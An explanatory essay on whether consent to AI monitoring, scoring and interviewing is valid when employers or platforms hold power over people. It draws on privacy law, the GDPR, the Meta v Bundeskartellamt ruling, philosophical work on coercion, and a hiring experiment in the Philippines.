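# Consent as a safeguard when AI deployers hold the power

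## What consent does and when it counts

Consent is an act by which a person permits something that would otherwise wrong them or be unlawful. Companies and public bodies that use AI on people often rely on it, because agreement from the person affected seems to settle whether the use is allowed. For example, a call-centre worker might log in one morning and find a notice saying that the employer has bought software that listens to every call, scores the worker's tone and pace, and sends the scores to a manager. The worker clicks a button below the notice marked "I agree". The worker could have declined, but the employer would have dismissed anyone who did.

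The click is supposed to change what the employer may do. Scoring someone's voice all day looks like an intrusion, but after the click the employer can answer that the worker allowed it. The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd gave this power its best-known name in *The Moral Magic of Consent* (1996), which observes that people can create and remove the rights and duties of others by making a decision. Someone who promises takes on an obligation, and someone who consents gives another person a right. The privacy lawyer Daniel Solove repeats Hurd's examples in *Murky Consent*. If the owner agrees, a person who would have been a trespasser is a dinner guest, and one who would have been a thief has received a present. Agreement also separates a handshake from a battery, and intimacy from an invasion of privacy. The outward act can be the same with or without consent.

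Hurd attached conditions to this power. A person can have the state of mind that consent involves and still change nothing morally, if it came from youth, insanity or duress. The worker who clicks has consented, but may not have given *valid consent*, meaning consent that succeeds in giving the permission.

Consent also has a scope. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to someone doing something to them under a certain description. The click did not permit the employer to use the scores to choose whom to dismiss if the notice described them as a training aid.

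### Competence, information and voluntariness

Doctors and medical researchers have worked out the conditions of valid consent in most detail. During the twentieth century, the rule that a patient must agree to treatment replaced an older ethic of trusting the physician's judgement. The Nuremberg Code, written in response to Nazi experiments on prisoners, made voluntary consent essential in research. Writers on medical ethics now generally hold that the person must be competent to make the decision. They must also be informed, meaning that they have heard what matters and understood it, and they must act voluntarily, free of coercion or other controlling pressure.

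These conditions apply far more strictly to consent than to refusal. A patient who refuses surgery because of a simple misunderstanding has not made an informed choice, but doctors still may not operate by force. So a deployer cannot argue that a worker's refusal of software doesn't count because the worker misunderstood it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several reasons for asking for consent. People usually know their own good better than an expert does, and care about it more. They have a claim to govern their own lives. Consent also protects them from deceit, coercion and exploitation. This last reason bears on the call centre, because consent gives little protection from coercion if the stronger party can coerce people into consenting.

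Most of the dispute about AI and consent concerns voluntariness. The call-centre worker is a competent adult, but even if the employer made the notice perfectly clear, the worker would still have to choose between the software and the job. Two terms describe that choice. The *cost of refusal* is what a person loses by saying no, compared with what they would have had if nobody had asked. A *power asymmetry* is a relation in which one side can impose heavy losses on the other, or withhold what the other needs, while losing little itself.

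Legal scholars broadly agree that such facts matter but disagree about how much. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), a survey of consent across American law, lists what makes an agreement less voluntary and so weakens its moral weight: force or threats, an imbalance of power between the parties, and limits on the weaker party's ability to change the proposal or reject it in favour of something else. These all come in degrees, but legal validity is mostly all-or-nothing, because a judge has to find either that the person consented or that they did not. Much of the argument over AI deployers is therefore about where to draw the line.

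Some writers would draw the line so that hardly any employment contract counted as voluntary. Karl Marx held that workers sell their labour "freely" only in appearance, because they must sell it to live. The American jurists Robert Hale and Morris Cohen argued in the first half of the twentieth century that the state helps to create this pressure, since property law leaves people without a living unless they work for an owner. If that is right, clicking to accept the notice adds little to a coercion that began with the job itself. But the argument applies to wages and working hours as much as to software, so it cannot show what is wrong with asking for this consent in particular. Showing that requires comparing the worker's position before and after the notice.

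### Deployers and developers

The employer in the example is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system on people, though it did not build the software. So are lenders that score applicants, platforms that allocate work to drivers and couriers, and welfare agencies that screen claims. The EU's AI Act similarly distinguishes the "provider", which develops a system or has it developed, from the "deployer", which uses it under its own authority. One organisation can be both, as when a delivery platform writes its own dispatch software.

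Usually, though, the person affected deals only with the deployer. The worker's contract is with the call centre, not the software firm. The call centre writes the notice, asks the worker to click to consent, reads the scores and decides what happens to someone who declines. Likewise, a rejected borrower has applied to a bank and may never learn which company supplied the model.

When the deployer is the one asking for consent, it is harder to meet two of the three conditions, that consent be voluntary and that it be informed. The deployer controls the job, the loan or the benefit, and someone else knows the system better. A call centre may be unable to explain how its software turns a pause into a low score, and a worker is unlikely to be better informed than the employer who wrote the notice.

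### Notice and choice, and express consent

Privacy law has two main ways of deciding that someone has agreed. In the United States the usual one is *notice and choice*. An organisation publishes a statement of what it does with personal data, and people count as consenting if they keep dealing with it or fail to opt out. As Solove recounts, this began in the late 1990s as self-regulation by websites. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, then backed it by pursuing companies that broke the promises in their own notices. In 1998 the commission thought people could easily exercise choice by "simply clicking a box on the computer screen." A year later Congress wrote the model into the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which requires banks to give customers a privacy notice and let them opt out of some sharing of their data. Some American laws are stricter. Companies that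 collect children's data online need a parent's express permission, for example, and health providers need a patient's authorisation for certain uses of medical records.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses *express consent*, which means a person has to do something to agree, such as tick a box or press a button. Silence and inaction do not count. The call-centre click would meet that requirement. Under notice and choice, by contrast, an organisation could post a notice and treat a person's continued dealings with it as agreement.

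Solove thinks both models fail, but that notice and choice is worse because it infers agreement from inaction, which is no evidence of agreement. Express consent at least records that the person did something, but people still act under pressure, lack the knowledge to judge the risks, and receive far too many requests. Solove would keep consent but let it authorise much less, and would place legal duties on whoever obtains it. The article deals with consumers who use apps, websites and shops, and Solove limits the argument to privacy consent. Workers are worse off in one respect, since most consumers can do without a given app more easily than an employee can do without a wage.

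### The GDPR test

Monitoring, scoring and ranking people nearly always involves their personal data, so in Europe the GDPR governs most of what AI deployers do. An organisation needs a *legal basis* to use the data. Article 6 lists six, and consent is only one. The others include necessity for a contract, a legal obligation, and the organisation's "legitimate interests" where the person's interests and rights do not outweigh them.

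An organisation that chooses consent must meet a demanding test. Article 4(11) defines consent as a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous sign of the person's wishes. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to prove that it obtained consent, and the person may withdraw it at any time. Judges and regulators must also look closely at any contract that is conditional on consent to data use the contract does not need. The recitals, which guide interpretation, explain "freely given". Under Recital 42, consent is not free if the person has no genuine choice, or cannot refuse or withdraw without detriment. Under Recital 43, consent should not serve as a legal basis where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the organisation, for example where the organisation is a public authority such as a welfare agency.

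The call-centre click does badly on this test. It is an affirmative act and may be specific and informed. But dismissal for refusing is a clear detriment, and European regulators doubt on principle that employees can freely give consent to their employers.

Invalid consent removes one legal basis for the monitoring but does not forbid it, so the employer can still look for another. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has kept the alternatives fairly narrow in a case about a social network. Data use counts as necessary for a contract only if the contract's main purpose cannot be achieved without it. An organisation can rely on legitimate interests only if it has told people what the interest is, uses no more data than that interest strictly requires, and would prevail when a court weighs both sides' interests. An employer relying on either ground would have to justify the software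 itself, and could not simply point to the worker's consent.

EU governments may widen the legitimate-interest ground. On 21 October 2026 they agreed a position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and related laws. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), objects that under the agreed text companies would generally have a legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI" and would not need to ask anyone. This is an opponent's reading, and noyb concedes that the text refers to the existing right to object in specific cases. The text is not law. White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments still have to negotiate it with the European Parliament and the Commission.

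Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organisation, if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. As Hurd described, consent here lifts a restriction that would otherwise protect the person. Some protection remains, because someone who has consented can still demand human intervention, give their own view, and contest the result.

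The call-centre software falls outside Article 22 as long as a manager really makes the decisions. If its scores automatically trigger dismissal, the employer needs one of the article's exceptions. Explicit consent is one, but it must be as free as ordinary consent. The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in the Digital Omnibus, but an early compromise text among the governments dropped the change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups.

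### Meta v Bundeskartellamt

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has considered how a large power imbalance affects consent, though in a case about Facebook rather than a workplace. To have a Facebook account, people had to accept terms that let Meta collect data from its other services and from their visits to outside websites and apps, and link it to their account. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, held that this abused Meta's dominant position and prohibited the practice. Meta sued, and the German court asked the CJEU, among other things, whether users can freely consent when the company asking dominates the market.

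In July 2023, in case C-252/21, the EU Court of Justice ruled that a network's dominance does not by itself prevent its users from giving valid consent. Dominance is still an important factor, because users may be unable to refuse without detriment. It may also create the clear imbalance described in Recital 43 of the GDPR, which makes it easier for the company to impose conditions that the contract does not need. The company has to prove that the consent was free.

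For consent to be free, the judgment also requires that users be able to refuse the unnecessary processing without giving up the service altogether. Meta must therefore offer them an equivalent alternative without that processing, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Users should also be able to decide separately about data from outside Facebook. If they cannot, a court must presume that their consent to the use of that data was not free. The CJEU left the German court to apply these requirements to the facts.

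The reference to a fee started a new argument, because a price can itself penalise people for refusing. The European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, advised that a fee must not be so high that it effectively inhibits a free choice (EDPB, 2024). It added that people who neither consent nor pay may suffer detriment if they lose a service that is decisive for their social life or access to professional networks. The board also concluded that large platforms will mostly fail to obtain valid consent if they offer only "a binary choice" between consenting to behavioural advertising and paying (quoted in the law firm Hunton's note, *EDPB Issues Opinion on Pay or Consent Models*).

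An employer can have power over an employee without dominating any market, so the call centre's lack of a monopoly would do little to show that its workers' consent was valid. The requirement of an equivalent alternative is harder to apply to employers. For a Facebook user, it means the same network without the tracking, but for the worker it would have to mean the same job at the same pay without the software. An employer willing to offer that would have removed the consequences of refusing that made the consent doubtful. Under the judges' approach, validity therefore depends much more on what happens to people who say no than on how large or powerful the other party is.

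### Refusal, understanding and repetition

People who say that consent "does not work" may mean that the person could not refuse, did not understand, or had faced so many requests that they stopped paying attention. Solove treats these problems under separate headings, and the distinction is useful because fixing one can leave the others unchanged or make them worse.

The complaint about refusal is that consent isn't voluntary. Only changing what happens when someone refuses can resolve it, such as by offering an alternative service, as in the Meta case. Better explanations will not resolve it and may make the worker feel more trapped.

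Consent can fail because people lack the information to understand what they are agreeing to, and AI makes this harder to fix. Solove argues that even experts cannot fully grasp what algorithms will do with someone's data. Short notices leave out important details, and hardly anyone reads long ones. Even a shopper who could refuse without losing anything may agree to profiling with no idea what it will reveal.

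*Consent fatigue* is the claimed tendency of people to consider requests for consent less carefully as they receive more of them. Experiments can test this claim about behaviour, which would hold even if every request were clear and people could refuse without penalty. The call-centre worker does not have consent fatigue, because there was only one notice and the worker may have read all of it.

Rules that guard against one of these failings can make another worse. The GDPR favours separate consent for separate purposes, to stop companies from bundling an unwelcome use of data with a service people need. The CJEU applied the same idea to the data Facebook collects outside its own platform. Each separate request lets people refuse one more use of their data, but it also gives them more to read.

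## The case for honouring an agreement between unequal parties

A defender of the call-centre employer can admit that the employer is far stronger than the worker and still hold that the worker's click was valid consent. People with little power agree to leases, loans and jobs every day, and most of those agreements bind them. If a gap in power alone cancelled consent, a poor tenant could never validly rent from a rich landlord. Defenders therefore care more about whether the stronger side made a threat or an offer than about how strong each side is.

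### Threats, offers and baselines

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply, and an offer is a proposal to make them better off if they do. Kiener writes in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that many theorists have assumed that only threats coerce, because threats restrict a person's freedom and offers extend it. A robber who says "your money or your life" takes away the victim's option of keeping both. An employer who offers a stranger paid work adds to the stranger's options without removing any.

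People are better or worse off only in comparison with some other situation. The American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 article on coercion shaped the modern debate, called that situation the *baseline*. It can be statistical, meaning what would normally happen, or moral, meaning what ought to happen. The two are usually the same, but Nozick gave an example in which they differ. A slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer by the statistical baseline, since the slave would normally be beaten, but a threat by the moral baseline, since nobody may beat the slave at all. Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient would prefer, and so called it a threat. Critics objected that the recipient's preference should not decide which baseline applies.

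The two baselines can also give different verdicts on the call-centre notice. By the statistical baseline, the notice is a threat, because the worker had the job without voice scoring and can now keep it only by accepting the scoring. By the moral baseline, it depends on whether the employer owes the worker continued employment on the old terms. If the employer may introduce new tools and dismiss people who refuse to use them, it has threatened only to do what it was entitled to do.

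Philosophers who hold a "moralised" view of coercion use the moral baseline. On their view, as Kiener explains, an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" coerces, but one who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not. They have good reason to separate the two, since if any prospect of dismissal cancelled consent, no employee could validly agree to a change of shift. Other writers define coercion without moral terms, so that a police officer who orders a gunman to drop the weapon or be shot is also coercing. But they often admit that they need a further value judgement to decide when coercion invalidates consent.

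### Wertheimer on having no better alternative

The political philosopher Alan Wertheimer turned the moral baseline into a two-part test, which Gauthier sets out in *Just Bargains*, a critique of Wertheimer. A proposal is coercive only if the person has no reasonable choice except to accept it and, if the person refused, the proposer would violate their rights or fail in an obligation to them. A lifeguard who demands a large payment before rescuing a drowning swimmer meets both conditions, because lifeguards owe swimmers a rescue. A prosecutor who offers to drop a serious charge for a guilty plea to a lesser one does not coerce the defendant, because the defendant has no right to escape prosecution.

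Wertheimer argues from a medical case that a lack of alternatives is not enough to invalidate consent. A doctor tells a patient with gangrene that she must agree to an amputation or probably die. She has no reasonable choice, yet nobody thinks her consent is void or that the surgeon commits battery by operating. If having no better alternative cancelled consent, the sickest patients could not authorise their own treatment. More generally, Wertheimer argues that people need the power to consent because they face scarcity and constraint, so the rules for valid consent have to work under those conditions.

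The same reasoning leads to a much less comfortable verdict when a mother cannot afford surgery that would save her child's life and a millionaire offers to pay if she becomes his mistress. Wertheimer thought the millionaire exploitative and probably immoral, but not coercive, because he owed her nothing and refusing would leave her no worse off than before the offer. The philosopher Joel Feinberg disagreed, holding that an offer coerces when it arranges someone's options so that they must comply or suffer an unacceptable consequence. Wertheimer can reply that the law may condemn the millionaire's conduct without denying that the decision was the mother's to make.

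### The charge that "coercion" is the wrong word

Hawkins and Emanuel (2005), in *Clarifying confusions about coercion*, make a related complaint about medical research and clinical care. They say coercion can happen there, but most of the ethical concerns called coercion are about something else. They advise people to avoid the word unless it clearly fits, and to get better at naming the actual concern.

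People most often misapply the word "coercion" to cases of poverty. A person who joins a drug trial to pay the rent may be in serious trouble, but the researcher has not threatened them. Some ethicists call this structural coercion, meaning pressure from social and economic circumstances. Largent, Emanuel and Fernandez Lynch, in *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, reject this use of the word and hold that "genuine offers cannot coerce." They distinguish coercion from *exploitation*, in which one side takes unfair advantage of the other, with or without consent.

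The distinction between coercion and exploitation matters because each calls for a different remedy. If paying a poor volunteer were coercive, ethics committees should cut the payment, which would leave the volunteer poorer. If the problem is exploitation, researchers should pay more, to compensate the volunteer fairly for the burden. The same reasoning suggests asking what people object to when they call an AI-scored interview coercive. They may think the software marks down certain accents, the employer keeps the recordings too long, or nobody can explain a rejection. An employer could fix each of these problems and still hold the interview.

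Bioethicists state Wertheimer's test differently, and the difference matters at work. According to *Payment in challenge studies*, which defends paying volunteers whom researchers deliberately infect, a coercive proposal must leave the person worse off than they would otherwise be. Payment is clearly not coercive on this test, since it adds an option and people can still decline. The call-centre notice is coercive, because the worker would otherwise have kept the job. An employer who wants to rely on Wertheimer needs the stricter wording, under which a proposal is coercive only if the worker also has a right to what they would lose. Tom Dougherty's cases, in which an illegitimate penalty for refusing cancels consent, bear on this requirement.

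### What happens if the law bars the deal

Defenders also argue from welfare. A person who accepts a poor proposal does so because every alternative looks worse. If the law refuses to recognise the agreement, that person loses what looked like their best option, and the others do not improve. People with few options lose the most. Defenders also appeal to respect, which Gauthier treats as a separate defence. Someone who may not bind themselves to an unattractive bargain has less control over their own life.

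A job applicant makes a stronger example than the call-centre worker, who already has something to lose. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who agree to have AI software score the interview. The applicant may have been out of work for months and have no other prospects, so their situation may meet the first part of Wertheimer's test. It does not meet the second, because employers do not generally owe strangers an interview, and an applicant who refuses is no worse off than before applying. On this reasoning their agreement is valid, and the employer may score the interview.

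If a legislature decided that such agreements do not count, the employer might replace the software with a human interviewer, and the applicant would lose nothing. Or it might interview fewer people and judge the rest by their CVs, and applicants with thin CVs would lose their chance to speak. Wertheimer recognised that bans can have either effect. He supported forbidding employers to demand sex in return for a job, because employers would still need staff and would hire them on better terms. He thought that a ban on the millionaire's proposal would merely end such proposals. So the welfare argument against restricting AI interviews depends on what employers would do without them.

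### What applicants did when they could choose

The most direct evidence comes from *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), an experiment in the Philippines with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer-service staff for large American and European clients. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025, PSG received 70,884 applications for entry-level jobs paying roughly $280 to $435 a month. A computer randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applicants to three groups. Human recruiters were to interview 13,557 of them, an AI voice agent was to interview 40,103, and the other 13,396 could choose between the two.

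The voice agent conducted interviews by phone, using the recruiters' interview guide. It began each call by disclosing that it was an AI and that a human would make the decision. Applicants then took a language and analytical test. Human recruiters reviewed the interviews and test results and decided whom to hire in all three groups.

| Outcome, as a share of all applicants in the group | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
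|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received 12% more offers, and its members were 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be employed after a month. Most of PSG's recruiters had expected the AI to do no better than they did. In their 2026 revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired through AI interviews were no less productive. The AI covered an average of 6.78 topics per interview, compared with 5.53 in human interviews, which gave recruiters more to judge. Recruiters knew which interviews the AI had conducted and may have marked them more leniently, although the better retention among those hired suggests that leniency is not the whole explanation.

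In the group with a choice, 13,079 people made one, and 10,255 of them (78%) chose the AI. Among applicants who applied online, 82% chose it, compared with 69% of those who came to a recruitment centre. These figures reflect more than a liking for AI. The AI was available at any hour, and its interviews took place sooner. Applicants who had not chosen within a set time got a call from the voice agent, which explained how it worked and asked them to decide. Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* suggests that applicants may also have expected fairer and more standardised treatment. In a survey that only 14% of invited applicants completed, 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI reported gender discrimination, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a person. Only 84 people in the two groups reported any.

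These results support the welfare argument. A law against AI interviews would have denied most of these applicants the option they preferred, and those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores than those who chose a person. If the interviews caused the gain in offers, applicants would have received about ten fewer offers per thousand applications without them. An experiment inside one company cannot show whether those offers were additional jobs or displaced applicants elsewhere. PSG's recruiters mostly judged whether each applicant met a standard rather than filling a fixed number of places, so the extra offers probably did not displace other PSG applicants.

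But a ban would probably not have left PSG's applicants without interviews. The company's recruiters were already interviewing thousands of people, and its business depended on filling jobs. Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs about $2.48 in a low-wage country and an AI interview between $1.30 and $3.03, depending on the vendor's price. Since AI would save about a dollar per interview at best, PSG seems closer to Wertheimer's employer who still needs staff than to the millionaire who walks away. The estimates are stylised, and a ban could well mean fewer interviews in a high-wage country, where Jabarian and Henkel put the cost of a human interview at $6.37.

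The choice group also weakens the case for making AI interviews compulsory. PSG let these applicants choose, and only 2,824 asked for a human, so the company would have needed human interviewers for about a fifth of applicants. Consent matters for those 2,824 people. The other 78% preferred AI, which is a reason to keep AI interviews available, but their preference does not mean that someone who would rather talk to a person has agreed to one. Among the AI interviews that the researchers analysed, 5% ended because the applicant was unwilling to continue with an AI, and another 7% failed for technical reasons.

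The experiment did not test AI scoring. Applicants accepted an AI interviewer knowing that a human would judge them, and some might have chosen differently if software had scored them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) write in *A Brave New World of Hiring* that employers now widely use AI to assess recorded answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, warns that a fluent automated conversation can still reward a speaking style unrelated to the job. Jabarian thinks voice AI currently suits high-volume, structured roles best. He took an unpaid advisory post at PSG after the study ended, and the paper states that the company had no part in the analysis.

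### What defenders concede

Nobody in this debate holds that every signed agreement is binding. Deception invalidates consent, so PSG could not have relied on its applicants' agreement if it had promised that humans would make the decisions and then let software make them. Threats to violate someone's rights also invalidate consent. *Compensation for cures*, which argues for paying volunteers in infection studies a premium, also accepts that exploitation undermines consent and that desperation can make it invalid. Wertheimer could not accept the point about desperation without qualification, because the patient with gangrene is also desperate.

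Unfair terms are a separate problem. Largent and colleagues would address them by improving the bargain, which an employer could do by deleting recordings promptly, paying applicants for their time or guaranteeing that a person reviews each rejection. Wertheimer wrote that there would be a case for banning exploitative deals if permitting them reduced the pressure to remove the injustice behind them.

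The defence of paid research also relies on a safeguard that most AI deployers lack. Largent and colleagues worry little about excessive payment because an independent committee must first find the study reasonable without counting the payment as a benefit. If such committees could not be trusted, they add, it would be wrong to invite people to take part at all. A University of Chicago ethics board approved the interview experiment. An employer that buys the same voice agent for ordinary hiring has no such board, so its applicants depend more on their own consent for protection.

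Defenders also accept that it matters who removed the person's other options. The philosopher David Zimmerman argued that an offer of badly paid work is coercive if the person making it also prevents the worker from finding something better. Largent and colleagues make a similar exception for researchers who have themselves eliminated the alternatives. An employer that used to interview everyone in person and then withdrew that option has also removed an alternative, so its defender has to say that applicants were never entitled to an in-person interview.

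### Who sets the baseline

Critics reply that the powerful help to decide what counts as the starting point. Gauthier compares two of Wertheimer's cases. A woman with gangrene would most like to live and keep her leg, but biology rules that out. A mother would most like her child to have surgery without becoming anyone's mistress, but the price of the operation and the state's refusal to pay rule that out. Wertheimer treats both obstacles as background. Gauthier answers that if the mother has a right to health care for her child, she is already worse off than she should be before a millionaire offers to pay for the surgery if she becomes his mistress.

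Permitting a deal can also worsen the background conditions. Gauthier cites Norman Daniels's argument that a market in dangerous work for extra pay tends, over time, to deepen the inequality that made people accept the work. Something similar could happen with interviews. The first applicants to face AI scoring can say that they are worse off than normal, because other employers still use people. Once most employers have switched, applicants can no longer normally expect a human interviewer, so the same proposal is no longer a threat by the statistical baseline. Employers would have changed the standard of comparison themselves, with the help of each applicant who agreed.

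A moral baseline does not move just because a practice becomes common, but people have to argue about where it lies, and they often look to the law for the answer. Where the GDPR applies, applicants already have some protection against purely automated decisions, and their consent is valid only if they can refuse without detriment. An employer there that interviews only applicants who accept an automated decision may be withholding something the others are entitled to. In a country without such rules, the same terms could pass as an offer.

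Some critics would not base the argument on entitlements. Lovett (2024), in *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion*, holds that coercion is objectionable because it creates asymmetries of power, and with them relationships of subordination like that of master and slave. On this account, the employer's power over the worker is itself part of the wrong. But it is hard to keep the charge of coercion from applying to every refusal. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, in *Are Markets Coercive?*, raises this objection against Robert Hale's claim that property is coercive because the state enforces the owner's right to exclude. The state also enforces people's rights over their own bodies, so by the same logic someone who declines to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it.

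To avoid that result, critics need an account of what people may rightly withhold from each other, and defenders need one to call the employer's proposal an offer. The applicant's agreement can't provide that account, because whether that agreement is valid depends on what the employer already owed the applicant.

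## The case that a penalty for refusing cancels consent

The philosopher Tom Dougherty agrees with Wertheimer that a threat cancels consent only if the threat is wrong. But he thinks threats can be wrong in more ways than Wertheimer allowed, which gives the call-centre worker a stronger case. *Why does duress undermine consent?* (Dougherty 2019) starts with a bully who threatens to smash someone's glasses unless they submit to a pinch. The victim agrees, but the pinch still wrongs them. To keep the problem manageable, Dougherty considers only penalties that someone attaches to refusing, and only people who know what the penalty is.

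### Boycott and Slander

One obvious explanation is that the victim did not agree voluntarily. Dougherty tests it with two cases about the owner of a nightclub in financial trouble. In Boycott, an unfashionable customer demands entry to the VIP area and says they will otherwise stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000 in profit. In Slander, the customer makes the same demand but threatens to spread false rumours, which would also cost the club $1,000. The owner gives in both times.

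The consent is valid in Boycott and invalid in Slander, yet the owner acts just as voluntarily in both, facing the same loss and having the same need to avoid it. Dougherty concludes that the difference lies in what the customer may do. A customer may stop visiting a club but may not damage it with lies. Some writers use "voluntary" to mean free of coercion, and in that sense the owner in Slander does not act voluntarily. But calling the consent involuntary then only restates that the owner was coerced, and does not explain why coercion matters.

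If this is right, evidence about a worker's state of mind may not settle whether their consent was valid. A worker may have considered the employer's notice calmly for a week and still given invalid consent, or signed in distress and given valid consent.

Two more cases count against another explanation, that the consent is invalid because the person asking is manipulating the victim. In Warning, someone knows that they will lose control and smash the victim's glasses if the victim refuses to be pinched, and says so out of concern for the victim. In Reputation, the victim learns from a reliable acquaintance that someone smashes the glasses of people who refuse to be pinched, and submits when that person wants to pinch them. That person may have had no plan to frighten anyone. The consent is invalid in both cases because the victim agreed only to avoid having their glasses smashed. So an employer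 known for dismissing people who refuse new software cannot defend its workers' signatures as valid consent by pointing out that it never meant to pressure them.

Dougherty thinks that Wertheimer's appeal to the victim's rights is often correct but too narrow. A terrorist who will bomb a city centre unless a farmer accepts a pinch does not threaten the farmer's rights, since the farmer lives elsewhere. But the terrorist wrongs the farmer by making other people's lives depend on whether the farmer accepts, and the farmer's consent is invalid. A manager who would cancel a whole team's bonus if one member refused monitoring would use the same method on a small scale.

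### The Complaint Principle

Dougherty's alternative relies on the idea of a complaint, meaning a person's grounds for holding someone else to account, for example by demanding that they stop, apologise or pay compensation. A worker who never dares to object can still have a complaint. Harm alone does not create a complaint. Someone whose crush starts a relationship with another person may be heartbroken, but has no complaint against the new partner, who was free to pursue the relationship.

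People normally cannot complain about something they consented to. A customer who asked a hairdresser to cut off most of their hair cannot object to having lost it. The bully tries to use the same defence by saying that the victim agreed to the pinch. The victim can reply that the bully obtained the agreement by wronging them and so may not rely on it, which means the victim can still complain about the pinch.

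The final version of the *Complaint Principle* generalises this reply. A person's consent is "defeasibly not valid", meaning invalid unless a special exception applies, when three things are true:

- the person consents only because someone is imposing a penalty on refusing;
- the person has a legitimate complaint against someone for making the penalty depend on their refusal;
- that complaint is about how the penalty changes the person's incentives to refuse.

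Dougherty added the last condition after an earlier draft because a threat can wrong someone in ways unrelated to the choice. Suppose the club owner's spouse threatens a boycott and, in doing so, humiliates the owner. The owner has a complaint about the humiliation, but customers are allowed to threaten to stay away, so the consent is valid. Similarly, an employer that breaks a promise to consult its staff before introducing monitoring has wronged them, but the broken promise alone would not invalidate their agreement to the monitoring.

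The principle also sets no minimum size for the penalty. Dougherty considered requiring that the person could not reasonably resist, but decided it is enough that the wrongful penalty made them agree. Hyams (2011), in *When Consent Doesn't Work*, defends a narrower rule, based on the idea that nobody should gain or lose from a violation of rights or the threat of one. A thief who takes an idle fishing boat, for example, must give up the catch as well as the boat. Rights obtained by threats are also gains of this sort, and treating the consent as ineffective removes them. On this view, consent is ineffective only if the threat concerns the person's rights and leaves no reasonable alternative to agreeing. Someone who pays £40 to avoid the theft of £50 has not effectively consented, but this is less obvious for someone who pays £100 to avoid the same theft.

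The two rules give different results for a worker who has a second job offer and signs anyway to avoid the trouble of moving. Under Hyams's rule, the other job may be a reasonable alternative, which would make the consent effective. Under Dougherty's rule, the consent is invalid if the threatened dismissal was wrongful and was the reason the worker signed.

### The webcam and the job

For example, Teleperformance, which runs call centres for large companies, told some staff outside the UK in 2021 that AI webcams in their homes would watch for breaches of company rules and send managers real-time alerts, according to Privacy International's *Teleperformance monitors workers with AI cameras*. In Colombia, it issued a contract that allowed the cameras, voice analytics and the storage of data about workers' relatives, including children, according to The Mac Observer's *Remote Workers Worry About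 Video Monitoring From Big Tech*. One worker signed, though she told NBC News that she worked in her bedroom and did not want a camera there. The company's spokesman replied that it was always looking to improve the experience of its employees and customers in Colombia, GRC World Forums reported.

Suppose a similar employer tells its home-based staff to accept AI webcams or lose their jobs. Some workers may welcome the cameras, perhaps as proof that they work hard. Their consent is valid if they would have agreed anyway, because the threat did not cause it. The principle applies to workers who sign only to avoid dismissal, but the employer cannot tell from the signatures which workers those are.

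It is harder to say whether those workers have a legitimate complaint. They may be able to object to the dismissal itself. They took a job that did not involve cameras in their homes and have done it well, so they might say the employer owes them either continued work on those terms or a reason for dismissing them that concerns their work. If they are right, the threat is like the one in Slander.

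The employer may answer that it owes nobody a permanent job. But even if the workers could not object to dismissal alone, they can object to the employer using the threat of dismissal to get their consent. Dougherty allows for this with a case of blackmail, in which someone who has received a racist email from a politician threatens to give it to the press unless the politician undresses in front of them. The recipient may publish the email, and the politician could not complain about that alone. But the politician can complain about the recipient making publication depend on this demand, so any consent is invalid. Similarly, an employer that could rightly close its call centre tomorrow might still wrong its workers by making their jobs depend on accepting a camera in the bedroom. Dougherty admits that he cannot fully explain why the blackmail is wrong, which leaves room for the employer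 to say that every job comes with conditions.

Some conditions are clearly acceptable. *Coerced Consent with an Unknown Future*, a later paper by Dougherty (2020), describes a coach who will drop a player from the team unless the player takes a steroid test. The player has no good complaint about that penalty, so consent to the test is valid. A camera in a secure office where staff read out customers' card numbers resembles the test, because it protects something the job depends on. A camera that films a bedroom and stores images of a worker's children is much harder to defend in that way, especially if the employer could check the work from recorded calls.

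If dismissing workers who refuse the cameras would wrong them, a large client's insistence on the cameras may excuse the employer without making the workers' signatures valid. Dougherty imagines a gangster who threatens to kill someone unless they threaten to break a club owner's windows. The person is justified in making the threat, but the owner still has a complaint against it, and the owner's consent is still invalid.

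Applicants are in a different position. Suppose the employer hires only people who accept the webcams. Employers do not normally owe work to strangers, so a rejected applicant's complaint looks as weak as the club owner's complaint about a boycott. Dougherty leaves offers for another occasion, but suggests starting with whether the person has a complaint against receiving the offer at all. An applicant might have one if the employer is exploiting their desperation, or if it is a public body that owes every candidate fair consideration. Without such a complaint, the applicant's consent is probably valid and the existing employee's may not be, although both signed the same form. An applicant who is hired may later want to withdraw consent and will then face dismissal like everyone else, but the employer can reply that this worker knew about the cameras from the start.

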